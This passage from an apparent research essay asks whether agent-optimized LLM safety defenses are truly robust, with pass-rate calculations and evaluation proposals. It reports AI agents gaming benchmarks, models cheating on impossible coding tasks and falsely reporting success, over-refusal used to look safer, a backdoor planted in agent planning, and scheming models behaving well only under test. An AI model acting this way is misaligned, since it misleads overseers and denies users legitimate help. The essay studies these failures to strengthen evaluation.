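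The defenses that Nasr and others broke show that many methods lower a static ASR but leave the worst case almost unchanged. They don't show how common such methods are among all the ideas a researcher might try, because nobody published the rest. Over-refusal, which Chen and colleagues call "the cheapest way to look safer", is also always available.

There is also some evidence that searches favor the easy methods. In catastrophic overfitting, gradient descent produced networks that resisted FGSM but had no robustness to PGD. In a milder case, agents optimized Petri audits directly, and the two winners out of 567 scored versions had used almost all the extra refusals that the gates allowed. A gate rejected any version whose over-refusal rating was clearly above the untrained model's, meaning that its whole 95% interval lay above a set limit. The winner's interval began at 1.024 on GLM-4-32B,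 where the limit was 1.024, and at 1.004 on Qwen2.5-72B, where the limit was 1.005.

Both winners also improved on all ten kinds of harm, so the search found real improvements along with superficial ones. But in the audits by Chen and colleagues, moving up within the top half of a leaderboard brought little or no extra safety. This suggests that a score becomes less reliable the longer agents optimize it.

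Failures can sometimes be found without a serious attack. In one study of image classifiers, simple checks such as planted adversarial examples would have exposed most of the faulty evaluations. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains why some of these checks don't carry over to language models. Automated attacks on language models often fail even when they are unlimited and the model has no added defense, so the failure of an unlimited attack is not the warning sign it is for image classifiers.

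### An illustrative pass rate

Suppose agents produce 10,000 candidate defenses, and 1% of them are robust. All 100 robust defenses pass a static test, but so do 20% of the other 9,900, which is 1,980. Only 100 of the 2,080 passing defenses, about 5%, are robust. If an adaptive test rejects 95% of the 1,980 false passes, it leaves 99 false passes and the 100 robust defenses, so the robust share rises to about 50%.

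In general, if π is the share of candidates that are robust and f is the share of the others that pass, then

$$\text{robust share of those passing} = \frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)f}$$

All the inputs are assumed: the 1%, the 20%, the 95% and the perfect pass rate for robust defenses. Nobody has measured any of them for agent-made defenses. The result depends heavily on π:

| Robust share of candidates | After the static test | After the adaptive test as well |
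|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 36% | 92% |

The closest real figure is from ICLR 2018, where two of nine published defenses (22%) held up. That is well above 5%, but those defenses had passed peer review, and one of the two was only slightly robust. Robustness is also a matter of degree, and the share would be much higher if "robust" only meant somewhat safer than an untrained model. All ten leading methods in the study by Chen and colleagues met that easier standard on a held-out benchmark.

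The calculation treats all passing defenses alike, but an agent reports the one with the best score. If defenses that pass without being robust tend to score higher than robust ones, as the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues did under FGSM, then robust defenses will make up an even smaller share of the top of a leaderboard than the calculation gives.

### Hidden and varied benchmarks

One objection is that better benchmarks already solve the problem. Agents that optimized one benchmark produced methods that didn't generalize reliably, but agents that had to improve their scores on several at once did much better, including on a benchmark they never saw.

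Using varied benchmarks probably did more to prevent overfitting than hiding the test questions. Chen and colleagues write that an agent cannot overfit a benchmark because it never sees the test questions. But the agents in their single-benchmark runs never saw the questions either, and their methods still failed to generalize, because the scores alone gave the agents enough information to fit one kind of test.

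*SafeEvolve* (2026) further supports using varied tests. It describes a defense for AI agents that improves written safety guidance and the model's training together, and tests it on three families of attack that played no part in its development. One of these, which plants a backdoor in the agent's planning, succeeded 2.5% of the time against the full defense. When the same model had only reinforcement learning, without the guidance, the planning attack succeeded 91% of the time, more often than before training. A fixed set of unfamiliar attacks was enough to expose that failure.

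In the calculation above, suppose varied tests cut the share of non-robust defenses that pass from 20% to 4%. The share of passing defenses that are robust would rise from 5% to 20%. That is a large gain for little money, but most passing defenses would still not be robust.

Nasr and colleagues explain why static tests can't close the rest of the gap. In most of machine learning, a model that has overfitted to familiar cases is still useful on those cases, but an attacker can look for whatever the defender left out, so real attacks will differ from the ones in any fixed collection. *SafeEvolve*'s three families provide evidence about three more kinds of attack, but an attacker can use other kinds.

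### Cheaper attackers

Agents can develop attacks as well as defenses. *Claudini* treats automated attack as the minimum test for a new defense, and raises the question of how automating both sides will change the balance between them. If attacks become as easy to produce as defenses, a team could test every result with a serious attack, and the kinds of failures that took years to emerge for image classifiers might emerge in days.

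Attackers have an advantage in such a race because anyone can check whether an attack works. An agent that optimizes attacks therefore gets a more reliable signal than one that optimizes defenses. But easily produced attacks only help if they find the weaknesses a determined opponent would find. The agents in *Claudini* did much worse without a library of published attacks, and human contestants broke prompt-injection scenarios that automated search had failed to break. As attacks become easier to produce, teams may also be tempted to put the attacker inside the research loop, although Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their attacks as a target for defenses.

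### Incentives

Human designers had reasons to test their own defenses weakly, since they wanted their papers accepted, reviewers preferred large improvements, and the designers chose the attacks themselves. An agent has no career to protect, and its operators can tell it to attack its own work as hard as possible. Some agents at Arcadia Impact built stronger attacks without being told to.

However, selection can inflate scores even if nobody intends it to. Gradient descent has no motives, yet it produced networks that withstood only the attack used in training. An agent that keeps whatever scores best is selecting in a similar way, and current models also cheat to get a result. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default,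 and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

Automated research has a clear advantage over the human record because a program can log every attempt. Readers of a conference paper can't tell how many failed ideas came before it. Chen and colleagues could report that each winner was the best of about 150 scored methods, and warn that its score was therefore too high.

### Failures without an adversary

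Many alignment failures don't involve an attacker. Of the ten that Chen and colleagues studied, only jailbreaks and prompt injection involve one by definition. When a model invents facts in a summary, the user isn't searching for the request that makes it do so. In such cases, the average score over realistic requests is close to what people care about, and a static test of those requests can measure it well.

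This objection limits how far the precedent applies more than the others. A decade of broken defenses is weak evidence about whether a lower hallucination score reflects a real improvement. But three problems remain even without an attacker.

The deception audits suggest that optimizing for a test can weaken its connection to the behavior it measures, whoever the users are. Rare failures also matter at a large enough scale, and a benchmark of 200 questions will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million requests.

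The remaining problem is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), points out that a scheming model could deliberately distort the evidence about how it will behave. It might behave well whenever it recognizes a test. The evaluator would then face an adversary after all, and a good average score on recognizable tests would be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

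### Which numbers to optimize

Schwinn and colleagues warn that research on language models may repeat the cycle of flawed defenses and later corrections. They blame the earlier cycle on a narrow focus on benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation, and say the field risks "treading water". They still want researchers to use numbers, but on simpler problems where the numbers are easier to trust.

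Researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use a slur, which is much easier to detect than harm in general. They could also train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular input. Evaluators would know that a successful attack exists, so an attack that found nothing would have failed. This method resembles Zimmermann and colleagues' use of planted adversarial examples for images.

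Schwinn and colleagues also give the case against this proposal, which is that success on a simplified problem can create a false sense of security. People found they could jailbreak most leading models by putting a harmful request in the past tense, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. An agent that optimized a key-hiding test could likewise learn to protect only one key.

They doubted that outsiders, who had re-tested more than 50 earlier defenses, would do the same for language-model defenses, because attacks had become too expensive. Later the same year, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language-model defenses. But that team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the result doesn't show that researchers with fewer resources could do this too.

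*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* makes a more optimistic case for metrics. In an alignment audit, an investigator looks for hidden problems in a model, such as a secret goal. AI agents can now do this, and researchers can measure how often the agents find a planted problem. The post proposes that researchers aim to build tools that raise this success rate on standard test models. It argues that with a shared number, newcomers would know what to work on and everyone could see which methods help.

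The post also has substantial caveats, and says only that the metric has "the right shape". Anthropic's team had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits and used it both to develop its agents and to test them. Methods that find planted problems may not find natural ones, and the tests will have to change as AI systems do.

An auditor's success rate at finding planted problems is safer to optimize than a static attack success rate (ASR). A defense can score well because the attack is weak, whereas an auditor scores well by finding a problem that is known to exist. But the auditor's success rate covers only the problems somebody thought to plant.

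A critic in the comments called numbers-go-up science an oxymoron, arguing that great science comes from new concepts that can't be compared numerically with old ones. The post's author replied that a good way to validate an insight is to solve a problem no one else can. The history of gradient masking partly supports both views. Athalye and colleagues explained why attacks were failing, a contribution that would have earned no credit on a robustness leaderboard. They showed the explanation's value by using it to defeat six published defenses completely.

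The forum post *takes on automating alignment* urges researchers to turn more alignment tasks into a form that agents can hill-climb. It acknowledges that this encourages reward hacking and suggests hiding the validation data and adding honeypots, which are baited opportunities to cheat. Honeypots can catch an agent that breaks the rules, but not one that follows them and happens to select a method that does well only on the test.

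### Research that is hard to check

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps establish that the next is safe. They argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is scheming. The main difficulty is what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

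People approve or reject the agents' work during training, so the mistakes that survive will be the ones people are least likely to notice. The results may also share hidden assumptions. If ten papers each provide evidence that a new model is safe, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave, someone who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

In the pass-rate calculation, about half of the defenses that pass one adaptive test are robust. If a second attacker also breaks 95% of the non-robust defenses, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first attacker's, the robust share rises to about 95%. If the second attacker misses the same defenses as the first, the share stays at 50%, even though each remaining defense has passed two adaptive tests. Agents based on the same model, or trained on similar data, could come closer to the second case.

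Chen and colleagues accept the argument about fuzzy tasks but say their own work is comparatively safe to automate, because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. This is only partly true of a static ASR, since a program can compute the rate objectively but someone still has to judge whether it is informative about attacks outside the test. Bowkis and colleagues list this kind of judgment, whether a model has improved or merely learned to satisfy a metric, among the fuzzy tasks that people still perform.

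Mistakes in robustness research can nevertheless be found more safely than mistakes in alignment, the work that worries Bowkis and colleagues most. They argue that repeated experiments can't be relied on to correct alignment mistakes, because the first sign of one might be the release of a dangerous model. A defense against jailbreaks, by contrast, can fail in a laboratory without causing harm. The image defenses failed repeatedly, but other researchers could show this by producing adversarial examples.

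Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a metric improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether an explanation fits the data. In conceptual research, they mostly have to evaluate the work by thinking about it. He is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, which he considers normal science, and wants to use it to help automate conceptual alignment research.

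In his terms, many defense designers treated a question of normal science as number-go-up. They checked that accuracy under attack had risen, but not whether robustness was the best explanation for the rise. Other researchers eventually corrected them using ordinary scientific methods, which supports his optimism about empirical work. The episode also shows that correction can take years when the people producing a number don't investigate it themselves.

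Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. This matters for robustness scores because a 2% attack success rate is stronger evidence of robustness when someone designed the defense before seeing the test than when the test was used to pick the best of 1,000 methods.

Carlsmith warns that mistakes in alignment may do more harm than mistakes in other AI research, where a failed training run can be repeated. A comment on the LessWrong copy of his essay goes further, suggesting that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Researchers can ultimately use revenue to tell whether an AI system is capable, but they have to rely on fallible human judgment to tell whether it is aligned.

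Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more confident. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that progress is already measurable in many areas, with automated audits measuring how aligned a finished model is and automated attacks measuring how well safeguards contain a model that might misbehave. In other areas, he suggests writing a scoring guide, letting agents optimize it, and revising it until it is hard enough to exploit. He expects people to be able to follow the work of a human-level automated researcher because that work is in their own field.

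Leike does not extend this confidence to systems far beyond human ability. He compares aligning them to "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also describes models as becoming more aligned, but says that this improvement is not keeping up with the higher stakes and that adversarial robustness remains unsolved.

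The weak-to-strong experiments by Wen and colleagues are a partial test of Leike's plan. Whenever the team fixed one way of gaming the score, the agents found others. The team spotted these tricks, as Leike would expect, because people could read what the agents were doing. But reading an agent's code would not necessarily reveal gradient masking. Experts had the code for SABRE and "Ensemble everything everywhere" but still had to attack both to learn how weak the defenses were.

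Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, raised a related objection in a reply to Leike that he also posted in the discussion of *Scalable oversight at Resolution*. He argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticize one another, and that a field would lose this protection if copies of a few similar models did the research. The record on image defenses suggests that the protection was already weak, since Nicholas Carlini worked on all five of the main re-evaluations.

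### Practical proposals

Most of these writers would agree that automated robustness research needs tests the agents can't simply optimize. The proposals differ in the resources they require and the errors they detect.

The strongest attack should be kept out of the agents' research loop. Suppose agents could revise and resubmit each of the 1,980 falsely passing defenses up to 20 times against the adaptive test, with an independent 5% chance of passing each time. About 64% of them, or 1,270, would eventually pass. The robust share of passing defenses would fall from 50% to 7%, even though the attack was no weaker. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues kept Petri audits out of the loop and used them only for the final test. The drawback is that agents can't learn from an attack they never face, and each time someone reports its results to them, it becomes a little less independent.

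Reporting attack success rate (ASR) at several attack budgets shows how quickly a defense fails as attempts accumulate, which a single rate can't show. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports both the average ASR over all attempts and the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. The training method it proposes barely changed the average ASR against human-written jailbreak templates. But many requests that at least one template had broken became resistant to every template tested, which the average alone would not have shown. Reporting results at several budgets takes almost no extra work if the evaluator has already run the attempts. It can't reveal a weakness that the attacker would miss at any budget, so it complements a separate attacker but can't replace one.

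A team could pay people to try to break the winning method. At $4 an hour per agent, a 48-hour run by five agents costs about $960 in model fees. Doubling that budget would pay for a human researcher at $150 an hour to spend 6.4 hours attacking the winner. Doing this for all 150 or so methods in a run would cost about $144,000, so it makes sense only for finalists. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers exactly how a defense works and making it easy for outsiders to try it. Human attackers are the most likely to bring ideas that the agents lack, but an unclaimed small prize may only mean that few skilled people tried.

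**A low static ASR should be used only as a filter.** In the calculation, the static test removes 7,920 weak defenses, so only 2,080 of the 10,000 candidates need the more demanding adaptive test. The cutoff should be generous, because a better method can look worse on a familiar attack, as ensemble adversarial training did. For the same reason, a team that can attack only 20 of the 2,080 should not simply take the 20 with the lowest static ASR. It could choose some at random, or choose methods that work in different ways.
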